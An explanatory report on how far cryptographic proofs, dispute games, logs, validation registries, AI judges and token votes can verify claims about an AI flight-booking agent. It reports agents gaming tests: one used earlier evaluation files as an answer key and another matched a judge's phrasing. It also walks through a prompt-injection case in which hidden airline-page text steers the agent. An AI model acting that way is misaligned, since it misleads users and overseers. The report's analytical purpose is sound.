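The operator of the flight agent made six claims to the traveller. The table shows how far a zero-knowledge proof and an undisputed result each go towards establishing them. A result is undisputed if the operator posted it with a bond and nobody successfully challenged it before the window closed. The table covers the case where the operator has committed to the model's weights and attached a web proof for the fare list.

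| Claim | A valid proof shows | An undisputed result shows | Main assumptions | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The named model ran | A model with the committed weights gives this reply | Nobody won a dispute over the reply | Proof: the equations describe the model correctly. Dispute: somebody honest had the weights and re-ran the model | Whether secret weights belong to the named model |
| The outputs follow from the inputs | The model computes this reply from this conversation and seed | Nobody won a dispute over the reply | The same, with the seed fixed before the run | Whether the reply is true or sensible |
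| The price came from the airline's site | The site sent this fare list | Nobody won a dispute over the fare list | The notary behind the web proof did not collude with the operator | Whether the site's price was right |
| The agent spent at most $400 | The committed amount is within the limit | Nobody showed a larger amount | The committed amount equals the amount charged | Charges by other routes |
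| The agent did nothing else with the card | Nothing about events outside the submitted run | Nobody produced a charge missing from the log | A complete record that the operator doesn't write | Other cards, other accounts and later dates |
| The agent chose well | At most that it followed a stated rule | At most that nobody showed a breach of the rule | Both sides agreed on the rule beforehand | Whether the choice was good |

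### The model and its outputs

A provider can cut costs behind its API without switching models. According to *FlashProve-Next*, it can round the weights to fewer bits, skip layers, truncate a long conversation, reduce the reasoning budget, or reuse its answer to a similar earlier request. A proof rules out all of these if its statement fixes the weights, layers, whole conversation and reasoning budget.

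The proof doesn't show when or where the model ran. A provider could answer the traveller from its ordinary floating-point service, then run the integer version on the same conversation and prove that run. *Seal, Then Sample* points out that a proof of such a replay is no evidence that the earlier run took place. *FlashProve-Next* accepts this limitation because recomputing a run afterwards takes at least as much computation as running the model honestly, so the provider saves none. The traveller is no worse off either, provided the replay gives exactly the text the traveller received.

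The operator rents the model, so only the provider can produce this proof. Grigor and colleagues concluded in 2025 that proofs, trusted hardware and re-running the computation were each insufficient on their own for agents that reach their model through an API.

A proof gives the same assurance whether or not anyone looks at it. Solberg notes that anyone can check it at any later time without the model's weights. If the traveller's bank questions the booking in two years, it can run the checking program on the saved proof. With only an undisputed result, the bank would know that no challenge succeeded before the deadline, and would have to re-run the model to learn more.

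The absence of a dispute is stronger evidence that a result is correct when challengers check more results. Suppose 1% of an operator's results are false and challengers re-run 5% of all results. Out of 10,000 results, 100 are false and challengers expose five of them, so 95 false ones remain among the 9,995 that stand. An undisputed result therefore has a 0.95% chance of being false, barely below the original 1%. If challengers re-ran 95% of results, the chance would fall to 0.05%. At low checking rates, the system protects the client mainly by deterring the operator from cheating.

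A zero-knowledge proof requires extra computation from the provider on every run, but it can hide the weights and the conversation. With a dispute mechanism, a result that nobody disputes takes little more computation than one ordinary run, even for a very large model.

### The price and the spending limit

Re-running the model can't show where the fare list came from, because the challenger has to use the recorded list. Both methods therefore need evidence from the time of the visit, such as a web proof. Checking a web proof takes little work, so the traveller can do it directly instead of waiting for a challenger.

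Checking the spending limit doesn't require a dispute game either, because any referee can compare two numbers. Both methods also need outside evidence that the amount matches the actual charge.

### Faithful runs with bad results

Suppose an advert on the airline's page contains hidden text telling AI booking agents to treat every departure before 09:00 as sold out. The model reads it along with the fares and pays $372 for the 12:40 flight. This attack, which places instructions in the data a model reads, is called prompt injection. *SecInfer* (2025) notes that OWASP, a software security organisation, ranks it as the top security threat to language models.

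The booking passes every check:

- The web proof is valid, because the site did send that text.
- The proof of the model is valid, because the model gives this reply to this conversation.
- An honest challenger who re-runs the model gets the same reply. A challenger who disputes it anyway will lose.
- The amount is under $400.

Both methods worked correctly. They check a result against a statement that the parties fixed beforehand, here that this model gives this reply to this conversation. The statement is true of the whole conversation, including the planted text. Adding honest challengers wouldn't help, since they would all reproduce the same mistake. A different model might ignore the hidden text and choose the $289 fare, but its disagreement wouldn't be a fraud proof, because the operator's claim was only about the original model.

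The parties could make the statement stricter by requiring the operator's software to strip hidden text from every page and asking for a proof that the filter ran. An attacker could then put the instruction in visible text, perhaps worded as an ordinary notice about the schedule, and the proof would still be valid.

A rule enforced outside the model limits the damage more reliably. Gopalakrishna notes that a manipulated agent can be made to write that its order is within the limit, but it can't produce a valid proof of a false statement. If the hidden text had told the agent to buy a $450 ticket, the gateway would have refused the payment. The attacker can still steer the agent towards any choice the rule allows, including the worst flight under $400.

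A model can give bad results even if nobody has tampered with it. Suppose it learned from examples in which "convenient" nearly always meant a midday flight. The committed weights then contain that habit, and every proof and honest re-run will reproduce it. The commitment lets the traveller detect that somebody has replaced the model, but finding out whether the original model was bad requires testing it on many bookings and judging the results.

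### Why "it did nothing else" is hard to show

After the first agent books the flight, the operator could start a second agent with the same card and have it buy a $45 lounge pass. If the operator submits only the first run, the proof is valid and a challenger who repeats that run finds no error, because neither check covers the second run.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the operator's own records can't rule out omitted payments. Suppose that in one history the agent made a single payment of $372, and in another it also bought the lounge pass but the operator left that payment out of the log. The two logs are identical, so any rule that reads only the log must give the same verdict on both. "Supported" would be wrong for the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Signatures and hash chains don't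 help, because they protect only the entries the operator submitted.

Zhao also cites a small test of this on the software that runs agents. Researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into its records. A hash chain over the software's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

Disproving the claim is much easier, because one undeclared charge is enough. A dispute mechanism could award the operator's bond to anyone who produces a charge missing from the log, and the challenger wouldn't need a GPU or the model's weights. But few people other than the traveller and the bank can see the card's charges, so a lack of challenges may only mean that neither of them looked.

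#### Logs that somebody else writes

*HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating what AI agents did, can reveal missing log entries. Separate programs called witnesses record every model call, tool call, message to another agent, memory write and handover of work, and number the entries on each channel. If entries 16 and 18 exist but 17 doesn't, somebody removed it. The check works only on channels that have a witness. A payment through an app that no witness monitors gets no number, so it leaves no gap.

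The services that an agent uses can also keep the record. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a design in which each service signs a receipt for what it observed, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. For the flight, the airline and the card processor would each sign a receipt. The operator can't forge these receipts because it doesn't hold the services' keys. In Figuera's tests, which used a simulated log on a laptop, creating a receipt took the service about 0.45 milliseconds of computing.

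A Merkle proof shows that a given receipt is in the log, but not that the owner has received every receipt they requested. If 20 receipts match the request and the log's operator returns only 10, each of those 10 still passes every check. Figuera lists three remedies. The log can sign a statement that the list is complete up to a certain entry, the owner can download the whole log and search it, or services can send receipts to several independent logs.

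Even a complete set of receipts covers only the services that issue them. An empty log could mean that the agent did nothing or that it acted somewhere else. Services also have little reason to take part, and Figuera says that none did in 2026.

#### One controlled way to pay

The traveller can establish more by controlling how the payment is made. For example, the bank could issue a card number for this one task that only a gateway outside the operator's control, like Gopalakrishna's, can use.

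The bank's list of charges to that number is then complete, and the traveller can compare it with the agent's log. If a payment in the log is on the bank's list, it happened, and if every charge on the list is in the log, none was left out.

The agent also needs an identifier that nobody else uses. In a teaching example that Zhao constructed, an agent's signed log shows three emails while the company's mail gateway shows four. The log passes verification, but the auditor can't attribute the fourth email to the agent because a person may have sent it from the same account.

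A full list of payments is easier to obtain for a blockchain account, because the ledger contains every payment from that account. If the ledger hides the amounts, a zero-knowledge proof could show that all the payments in a given period totaled less than $400 without revealing them. The proof would not cover payments from other accounts.

With such a record, the traveller can replace "it did nothing else" with a claim that someone can settle. Zhao requires an auditable claim to specify four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. For the flight, the claim might be "Between 1 and 30 June, the bank's record for this card number shows exactly one charge, $372 to the airline." This is narrower than the operator's original claim. It doesn't cover July or rule out that the agent sent the traveller's passport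 number to a stranger.

### ERC-8004's validation registry

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a draft Ethereum standard for publishing evidence about agents, proposes three registries, which are smart contracts that anyone can read. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to its description, the reputation registry collects feedback from clients, and the validation registry records checks on an agent's work.

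A later version on Ethereum's site for such standards sets out how a validation works:

1. The agent's owner, or somebody the owner has authorised, sends a request. It names one validator and links to the data needed for the check, including the inputs and outputs. A hash commits the owner to that data.
2. The validator checks the work by whatever method it uses. The text gives four examples: stakers who re-run the job, verifiers of zero-knowledge proofs about models, services that report evidence from trusted hardware, and trusted judges.
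3. The validator posts a number from 0 to 100. It can use 0 for failure and 100 for success, or anything in between. It may add a tag, a link to its evidence and the evidence's hash.
4. The contract stores the number with the hash of the request, the validator's address, the agent's number, the tag and the time of the update.

The validator can respond more than once, for instance with a provisional result before the challenge window closes and a final one afterwards. The standard leaves rewards and slashing to each validation service.

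A recorded 100 for the flight booking would show that the validator at this address gave this number to the data with this hash. The number's meaning depends on the validator's method. If the validator checks zero-knowledge proofs, 100 could mean that the model computed the reply. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, one developer described a service that runs a halving dispute game and finalises the result after 24 to 48 hours. A pass from that service could mean only that nobody won a dispute in that time.

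A trusted judge's score is an opinion. Another participant in the *ERC-8004* thread operates a validator that judges whether an agent's proposed action is sound before the agent carries it out. In the participant's example, a verdict of "caution" is recorded as 78. If two other validators confirmed the flight's computation with scores of 100, the registry's summary function would return an average of about 93 unless the reader filtered by validator or tag. That average would mix two reports about a computation with one opinion about a decision. The participant suggests a fixed set of tags for the kind of check, so that readers can separate the two.

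Tags help only if readers know what they mean. In its guide to the registry, the blockchain infrastructure company Quicknode (2026) warns that a "safety" score has no auditable basis if the request doesn't link to a definition of the test. A higher score may also be better in some entries and worse in others. Ethereum's *ERC-8126*, another draft standard, produces a risk score from 0 to 100 and lets providers post its results to the same registry. If a high score means high risk, as the name suggests, a 90 could be a warning in one entry and close to a full pass in another.

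One contributor to the *ERC-8004* thread lists findings that could look alike in the registry: somebody confirmed the agent's identity, checked the source of its input, checked its permissions, verified a proof, or confirmed which program used those permissions. The contributor proposes that each request contain a hash of the exact claim, including who gave permission, the program, the rule, the input and the output. A reader could then tell a pass for the spending limit from a pass for the model's identity.

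Even a clearly labelled score leaves out the runs that the owner never submitted. Only the owner's side can request a validation, and it chooses the validator. An operator could submit its best 50 bookings out of 1,000 and score 100 on each. A validator might also take a bribe or collude with the operator. *ERC-8294*, a draft extension, treats reliance on a single validator as a weakness and proposes a common interface for networks of validators. A network makes a false score harder to buy, but it can still check only the bookings that the operator submits.

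Blockchain records can also carry planted instructions. A developer in the *ERC-8004* thread points out that agents read names, descriptions and contract data from the blockchain as part of their input. These records are permanent, so hostile text in them could reach every agent that reads them later. The developer proposed a companion standard to deal with this.

Most of this still concerns a design, because the validation registry isn't part of the official deployment on Ethereum's main network. Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, a September guide from the infrastructure company Alchemy, says the project withdrew the registry to rework it with trusted-hardware developers, while the identity and reputation registries have been live since January. Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, a copy of the project's contracts adapted for the Filecoin blockchain, still includes the validation code, with a warning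 that this part of the standard is under active discussion. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found no validation registry on the main networks of Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain or Base.

Without it, a client who consults ERC-8004 has only the reputation scores, which are easy to fake. Xiong and colleagues studied all the feedback on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and attributed 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base to coordinated groups of accounts. Fabricating or destroying a reputation cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. After they removed the suspicious feedback, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had no feedback left.

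## Why do subjective claims resist both methods?

Even if every reviewer in ERC-8004's reputation registry were genuine, a score of 90 for the flight agent would still be an opinion. Neither a faster prover nor a more watchful challenger can establish the operator's last claim, that the agent chose well.

### What both methods need

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a stated computation was done correctly, so without a computation there is nothing to prove. A dispute game needs a rule both sides share, because the referee settles the dispute by applying it to a single step.

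Suppose the operator says that 12:40 was a convenient time, but the traveller would rather have left at 06:05 and saved the $83. Neither has miscalculated, but they never agreed on a rule for what counts as convenient, so there is no wrong step for the search to find or instruction for the referee to execute.

Both methods could check a departure time against an agreed window, such as 09:00 to 15:00. But nobody stated a window, so neither method has a rule to apply, and even much faster proofs wouldn't help.

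The parties also have to set the rule before the booking. An operator who writes it afterwards can justify the 12:40 flight by saying the traveller could sleep in, or the 06:05 by saying it reaches Berlin before lunch.

Even if the traveller's preference is a fact that a good enough program could predict, a proof about that program would show only what it predicted. Somebody would still have to ask the traveller whether the prediction was right.

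### Four kinds of claim

The claims that people make about an agent's work differ in what could settle them:

| Kind of claim | Flight booking | Other agent work | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computable | The recorded charges total at most $400 | The code passes these 200 tests | A program, run on records that both sides accept |
| Factual, but outside the computer | The plane left on time | The parcel arrived | A trustworthy record of the event |
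| Intersubjective | A trip with a 19-hour stopover is not convenient | The report is about the wrong company | The agreement of informed observers |
| One person's preference | Leaving at 12:40 was worth $83 | The report's tone suits the client | That person |

In this field, the term "intersubjective" comes from EigenLayer, a platform that lets people who have deposited money to secure Ethereum pledge the same deposit behind other services, including EigenAI. Eigen Labs, the company behind the platform, defines the term in a white paper on its EIGEN token, which CoinDesk's *The Protocol* (2024) covered. A task is intersubjectively verifiable if "any two reasonable, observant humans will agree" on whether a worker failed at it. The paper's example is a service that reports market prices to a blockchain and claims that one bitcoin is worth one dollar. The blockchain cannot check this, but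 anyone who looks up the price can see that it is wrong.

Some of these faults, such as refusing to include someone's transaction, are visible only to people watching at the time. If the operator's cancellation page was down for an hour last night, an observer who first looks this morning may find no trace of the outage.

In a blog post on the token, Eigen Labs leaves matters of taste, such as which restaurant is the best in New York City, out of the scheme because observers may disagree about them. It also leaves out faults that only the victim can see. If the operator leaked the traveller's passport number, the traveller might find out, but an outsider couldn't rule out that the traveller had leaked it.

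Eigen Labs would probably count the plane's departure time as intersubjective, since anyone can look it up. The table separates it from the 19-hour stopover because a better record can settle a question of fact. Once the airport signs the departure time, comparing it with the timetable is a computation. Everyone already has the full itinerary, but people still have to judge the stopover.

The same word can also fall under different kinds. Nearly everyone would call the stopover inconvenient, but reasonable people disagree about 06:05 and 12:40.

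Even human agreement works better when the rules are written in advance. The white paper describes a setup phase, in which participants fix the rules, and an execution phase, in which each participant can apply them alone. A service that relies on the token must define faults unambiguously, because observers who first have to negotiate what a rule meant may never agree.

### Writing a checklist

The most direct remedy is to write the missing test. The traveller could ask for the cheapest refundable flight that leaves between 09:00 and 15:00, has at most one stop and costs no more than $400. A program can check all of this against the fare list, and the $372 flight passes.

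Quality is hard to reduce to a checklist. A client who orders a market report might require ten sources, quotations that match those sources, and a section on risks. An agent could meet every requirement while citing ten articles that all repeat one press release. A verifier can check each requirement, but the parties can still disagree about whether the requirements covered what the client wanted.

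Moving the disagreement to the list is still useful, because the client can argue about the list before paying for anything and reuse it for many reports.

Adding plausible criteria to a quality score doesn't necessarily improve it. In *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) combined six measures to score 2,000 model outputs and compared the scores with a reference measure of quality. How well the output fitted the question had a correlation of −0.44 with the reference, and agreement among the scoring models had one of −0.38, so worse outputs tended to score higher on both. The combined score had a correlation of 0.51, where 1 is a perfect correlation, but the best single scoring model reached 0.75. The paper still contains unfilled template notes, so the exact figures deserve caution.

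### Scoring the output with a model

Instead of writing a list, the parties can let another model judge the result. Zhang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Proof of Quality*, propose this as a replacement for checking the computation, on the grounds that customers pay for a good answer and don't care how the provider produced it:

1. One machine runs the large model and returns a response.
2. Several assessors each run a small scoring model on the question and the response.
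3. Each assessor publishes its score in encrypted form, and releases the key only when enough scores are in, so that nobody can copy.
4. The network averages the scores and pays the machine accordingly.

Scoring takes very little computing. The largest scoring model in the paper handled more than 1,600 question-and-response pairs a second on one A100 GPU.

The scorer sees only text. In the paper's example, a user asks about the weather in the next two hours and gets the answer "Mostly cloudy", which fits the question equally well if the sky is clear. Chan and colleagues add that a good score doesn't show which model ran, so a provider can bill for a large model and serve a small one whenever the scorer can't tell their answers apart. They also expect providers to learn to tailor their answers to the scorer.

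Experiments with model judges support that worry. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges that had a reference answer to compare with, which should have made judging easy. They still accepted replies with no solution in them, such as a lone colon or "Let's solve this problem step by step," up to 80% of the time, depending on the judge and the test set. Training a judge on cut-off answers marked as wrong made it much more resistant to these tricks, but a provider could look for others.

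An agent can raise its score from a judge without improving, even when nobody is trying to cheat. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) studied agents that revise themselves and keep the changes that a judge scores higher. One change added nothing of substance but matched the judge's phrasing, and the score rose. The researchers had tuned this judge until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on 15 directories of code, but it agreed only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

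A scorer can also reward the wrong provider. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) simulated a payment scheme with five language models and five scorers. On question answering, one scorer's ratings correlated negatively with the reference quality (−0.635). TinyLlama, a very small model, had 38% of the best model's quality but earned 92% as much per job, partly because the scheme also pays for speed.

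The simulation tested tampered scores, but no provider wrote outputs to exploit the scoring method. The scorers also compared each output with a reference answer, which a live service wouldn't have. Both choices probably make the results look better than they would be in practice. The scorers measured quality by word overlap with the reference answer, which is a crude measure for summaries.

Model judges can still be useful. In *Fortytwo*, Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025) had a group of models rank one another's answers by comparing them in pairs. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the top-ranked answers were right 85.9% of the time, compared with 68.7% when the same models took a majority vote. The researchers could measure this because the questions have an answer key, but there is no key for the tone of a report, so nobody can say how often a ranking of tone is right.

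### Proving what a judge said

A prediction market, where people bet on events, can't pay out until someone declares the outcome. Alves and colleagues propose AI judges for this, and for insurance claims and votes in online organisations. Their system, EigenAI, would guarantee that a published ruling is exactly what the declared model returns for the declared request.

Suppose a market takes bets on whether the Lisbon flight will leave on time, and an AI judge settles them. Before anyone bets, the organisers publish the judge's model, instructions, random seed and rule for collecting news reports. Nobody can then bribe the judge or re-run it until it gives a convenient answer, and bettors can test it on old cases first. These are advantages over an arbitrator whom people have to trust.

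The guarantee doesn't cover whether the ruling is right. A judge that agreed with people 51.9% of the time would have every ruling certified, including the wrong ones. A bettor who disputes a wrong ruling will lose, because a re-run gives the same ruling. Whoever writes the rule for collecting reports also influences the result, because those reports are the judge's only information.

Zhang and colleagues considered proving the scoring model in their scheme, but in 2024 they knew of no cryptographic method efficient enough to do it. Their scorers are under 2 GB, far smaller than the 32-billion-parameter model that Solberg's Sable can prove, so proving them is probably now practical. A proof would stop assessors from inventing scores, but a reply that fools the scorer would still earn a high score with a valid proof.

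### Tests and specifications

Programming is a partial exception, because people can often say exactly what a program should do. Suppose a client asks an agent for a function that sorts a list of numbers. A zkVM could prove that the function passed a test requiring it to turn [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3], but a function that always returns [1, 2, 3] would also pass.

A formal specification covers every possible input. For a sorting function, it requires the output to be in ascending order and to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. If the specification's author forgets the second condition, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A proof assistant can check a proof that a function always meets both conditions. Hardly anyone would then dispute that the function sorts correctly, so that claim has become computable. A claim that the code is easy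 to read has no comparable specification.

Agents can also pass tests without doing the work. In early runs for *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents could read files containing results from previous evaluations, and at least one used them as an answer key. The researchers noticed because one test was accidentally impossible to pass, and the cheating runs passed it. A proof that those runs had passed every test would still have been valid.

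Model judges do better at spotting this kind of cheating than at rating quality in general. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of agents that cheat on programming tasks, GPT-5 raised one false alarm on the unambiguous problems and missed no known cheating. Many judges missed cases on a problem with an incorrect test, where what counts as cheating is debatable. According to the paper, larger programs will probably be harder to judge than short contest problems.

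### Comparing two models with rival experts

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) extends the idea behind dispute games from checking a computation to judging which of two models is more accurate. The judge, called the learner, has little computing power and hears from two provers, at least one of whom is honest.

Suppose two models each predict whether a million flights will leave on time, and they give different predictions for only 100 of them. Only those 100 matter for the comparison, because any other mistake is one that both models make. But a random sample of 1,000 flights has less than a 10% chance of including even one of them. The protocol gets around this with the provers' help:

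1. The provers help the learner draw a random sample from the cases where the models disagree. The learner's checks ensure that the sample is fair as long as one prover is honest.
2. The provers report the true answer for each sampled case.
3. If their reports differ, the learner looks up one disputed answer itself and then uses the reports of the prover who was right.
4. The learner picks the model with fewer errors in the sample.

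The learner therefore looks up the truth only once. In the simplest setting, where every case is equally likely and each answer is either right or wrong, the model it chooses will, with high probability, make at most 1 + ε times as many errors as the better model. The number of samples grows with 1/ε². If the better model is wrong 2% of the time and ε is 0.1, the chosen one is wrong at most 2.2% of the time. For other error measures and cases that are not equally likely, the factor rises to 3 + ε, which raises the limit in this example to 6.2%. With only one prover, the learner would need to look up nearly every answer to get comparable accuracy.

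Without prior knowledge of the models, the provers' work can grow exponentially with the length of the input, and the researchers prove that no general protocol of this kind avoids that growth.

The protocol also needs a true answer that somebody can obtain, even if it is expensive. The researchers' example is predicting how proteins interact, which scientists can check by making the proteins and imaging them. Whether a departure was on time can also be checked. But only the traveller can say whether a booking was "convenient". The traveller could easily answer the learner's one question, but the honest prover would need the traveller's answers for all the other sampled bookings too.

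### Asking the traveller

When a claim is about one person's preference, the best test is whether that person accepts the result. The agent can show the traveller both fares before it pays. If the traveller signs a message approving $372 for the 12:40 flight, any computer can check the signature, and the gateway that controls the card can refuse payment without it. This replaces the claim that the agent chose well with the computable claim that the traveller approved its choice.

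A traveller who saw only the $372 fare might have approved it without knowing about the cheaper one. The message the traveller signs should therefore include a hash of the complete fare list, with a web proof that the list came from the airline, and the traveller's own device should display the fares from that list.

Each question also takes the traveller's time, and the fare may disappear before they answer. An agent that asks about every step saves its user little work, so it makes sense to ask only about choices that are expensive or hard to reverse. If the ticket is refundable, the agent can book it first and let the traveller cancel.

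Acceptance works less well as a condition for paying the operator. If a traveller can avoid the fee by calling a flight inconvenient, they can do so even when the flight was fine, and nobody can prove that they were lying. The operator can protect itself by charging for the search whether or not the traveller takes the flight.

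## Can a vote, a panel or a debate settle what a computation cannot?

When a traveller refuses to pay because a flight was "inconvenient" and the operator disagrees, the usual remedy is to let somebody else decide. Several systems do this without a court. Like optimistic verification, they accept a claim by default, but people vote to settle a dispute instead of having a referee execute one step of the computation. Researchers have also proposed having two AI models argue in front of a judge.

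### UMA's optimistic oracle

An oracle, in blockchain jargon, is a service that supplies smart contracts with facts from outside the blockchain. UMA runs one that accepts questions in ordinary language. UMA describes the procedure in its documentation:

1. Somebody posts a question with instructions for answering it, a reward, the size of the bond and a challenge window.
2. A proposer answers the question and deposits the bond.
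3. If nobody objects before the window closes, the answer stands, and the proposer gets the bond back plus the reward.
4. A disputer deposits a bond too. The question then goes to people who have staked UMA's own token. They have 24 hours to submit their votes in hashed form and another 24 to reveal them, so that nobody can copy.
5. An answer wins when at least 65% of all staked tokens back it. Stakers who voted for another answer, or didn't vote, lose part of their stake to the winners.

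The loss is about 0.1% of the stake per vote, and customers currently choose windows between two hours and two days, according to UMA's FAQ.

The best-known customer is Polymarket, a site where people bet on events by buying shares that pay $1 if the bet is right. Polymarket typically sets the bond at $750 and the dispute window at two hours. The first dispute leads to a second proposal. If somebody disputes that too, a debate of 24 to 48 hours follows, then a vote of about 48 hours. A disputed answer takes four to six days to become final, compared with about two hours for an undisputed one.

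Suppose the operator uses the same terms to claim that the flight left at a convenient time. A traveller must deposit $750 to dispute this claim about a $372 ticket. A successful disputer receives half the proposer's bond, $375, and an unsuccessful one loses the whole $750. Disputing therefore pays only if the chance of winning, which depends on how the voters decide, is above two thirds.

Few questions reach a vote. UMA's documentation says that 99.8% of requests settle without one, while *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) puts the share of disputed proposals at about 1.5%. Both figures may be right, since a first dispute on Polymarket doesn't trigger a vote. In a blog post, UMA puts disputes at 2% and says that over 80% of these are about timing, typically because somebody proposed an answer before the event was over. That leaves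 about 0.4% of answers disputed on the substance. The post then concludes that voters agree in 99.6% of the requests that reach a vote. That doesn't follow, because 99.6% is the share of all answers that nobody disputed on the substance, and it doesn't measure how voters split.

### The Zelensky suit market

404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* reports that Polymarket opened a market on 22 May 2025 on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit before July. Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* reports that the answer would be Yes if somebody photographed or filmed Volodymyr Zelensky "wearing a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025 ET". The excerpts of the rule in the press do not define a suit.

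On 24 June, Zelensky went to a NATO event in a jacket and trousers that seemed to be of the same fabric, though their cut was less traditional than a Western business suit's. The BBC, the New York Post and Reuters were among the outlets that called it a suit, according to Protos' *Polymarket’s $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today*. But UMA's voters had already settled the same question in May, when they decided that a similar outfit wasn't a suit.

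Three disputes followed. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the share of the vote for each answer:

| Dispute | "No suit yet" | "No suit" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | 92.74% | – | 7.26% |
| 30 June | 93.76% | 0.24% | 6.00% |
| 4 July | 1.30% | 93.25% | 5.44% |

"No suit yet" is the option for a proposal made too early. After the deadline passed, the same majority switched to "No suit". The market closed as No on 8 July, two weeks after the NATO event.

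The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* puts the total trading volume at $242 million, more than 57% of it in the last six days, after the market should have settled. So people traded about $138 million when there was nothing left to learn about Zelenskyy's clothes, and they were betting on how UMA's voters would decide. Yes shares never cost more than 20 cents in those six days, which suggests that most traders expected the voters to follow their earlier rulings.

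The result was not clearly wrong. A menswear expert told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but most people wouldn't think of it as one. Voters who stuck to their ruling from May were at least consistent, as courts try to be. Traders on the losing side accused large token holders of manipulating the vote. UMA's co-founder denied it, and The Defiant found no proof.

The case undermines the idea that a large majority shows that informed observers agree. Over 93% of the votes went one way, although several large news organisations had reached the opposite conclusion. A majority that large would be expected if the answer were obvious, but also if it were unclear and everybody voted for the likely winner.

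### More disputes and few voters

Disputes over wording continued in 2026. In March, Polymarket held back payouts on whether Ayatollah Ali Khamenei was "out" as Iran's supreme leader by 28 February, while traders, who had wagered over $115 million, argued about the timeline of the attack (Bloomberg, *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated*, 2026). In June, an interim agreement with Iran led to a dispute over whether it met a market's requirement of a "permanent" peace (Dina, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, 2026). A vote that month settled whether the company Strategy had sold any bitcoin by 31 May, with 98.6% of the voting power for No, and traders protested again (The Block, *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*, 2026).

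Bloomberg counted nearly 2,000 disputed Polymarket contracts in a year. There were 230 in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier, and those 230 had over $1 billion in trading. Bloomberg's analysis of past votes found that nine anonymous wallets had effectively gained control of the most contested outcomes.

The Defiant (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation from May that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to live Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the disputed contract. The penalty for a wrong vote does little to deter voters from favouring their own bets. A voter with $1 million staked loses about $1,000, so a bet worth $20,000 matters far more to them if they have enough votes to affect the result.

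UMA's main protection is that an attack would destroy the value of the attackers' own tokens. Stakers must wait a week to withdraw, and UMA expects the token's price to collapse during that week if 65% of the stake has voted for a false outcome. This argument is stronger for a blatant lie than for an arguable ruling like the one on the suit, which may not move the price. The protection also depends on how much the token is worth. In July 2025 all UMA tokens were worth about $95 million, compared with $242 million in trading on the suit market. That comparison exaggerates the danger somewhat, because volume counts a share every time it changes hands and the vote paid out a smaller sum. Still, *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, notes that successful attacks which depress the token's price would make the next attack cheaper.

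Voters raised the share of votes an answer needs to win to 65% to make such attacks harder. UMA's proposal for the change lists the drawbacks. A higher threshold makes it easier to block a result. When no answer reaches 65%, the vote starts again, and after five repeats the system drops the question without an answer. According to *SoK*, the five largest wallets held 45.6% of the votes and the 13 largest held over 65%. By acting together, the owners of the five largest could therefore have stopped any answer from winning, and the owners of the 13 largest could have chosen the answer.

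Polymarket and UMA have also changed who may propose answers. *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed a version of the oracle that Polymarket manages, with disputes still going to UMA's voters. Since it passed on 6 August 2025, only approved parties may propose answers, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025). This should reduce premature proposals, the most common cause of disputes. Yet the monthly number of disputed contracts almost tripled between late 2025 and April 2026, though some of that increase may reflect more markets.

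Polymarket now settles some questions without a vote. Bets on whether a price will go up or down use a feed from Chainlink, another oracle company, and a fixed comparison of two averages, so the same data always give the same result. In October 2026, Polymarket announced a new version of its contracts that can take answers from UMA, Chainlink or other sources, according to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026). A different source would help with concentrated votes, but somebody would still have to decide what "permanent" means.

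### Paying voters to predict other voters

UMA calls its vote a Schelling-point mechanism, after the economist Thomas Schelling. People who can't talk to each other but want to give the same answer tend to pick the most obvious one, which is the truth when the truth is obvious. *SoK* compares this arrangement to a Keynesian beauty contest, in which judges win by guessing which contestant the other judges will choose.

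The payments do not reward a voter for being right when most others are wrong. Suppose a voter with $1 million staked was sure that Zelensky wore a suit, but expected over 90% of the votes to go the other way. Voting honestly would cost about $1,000. Voting with the majority would earn about $70, the voter's share of what the minority lost on 4 July, leaving aside penalties for absent voters.

Defenders argue that when the question is clear, the truth is each voter's best guess at how the others will vote. This is probably right for a question like who won a football match. When the question is unclear, the best guess may come from precedent, a rumour or the largest voter's known opinion. Even when ballots are secret, voters can see opinions that others post elsewhere.

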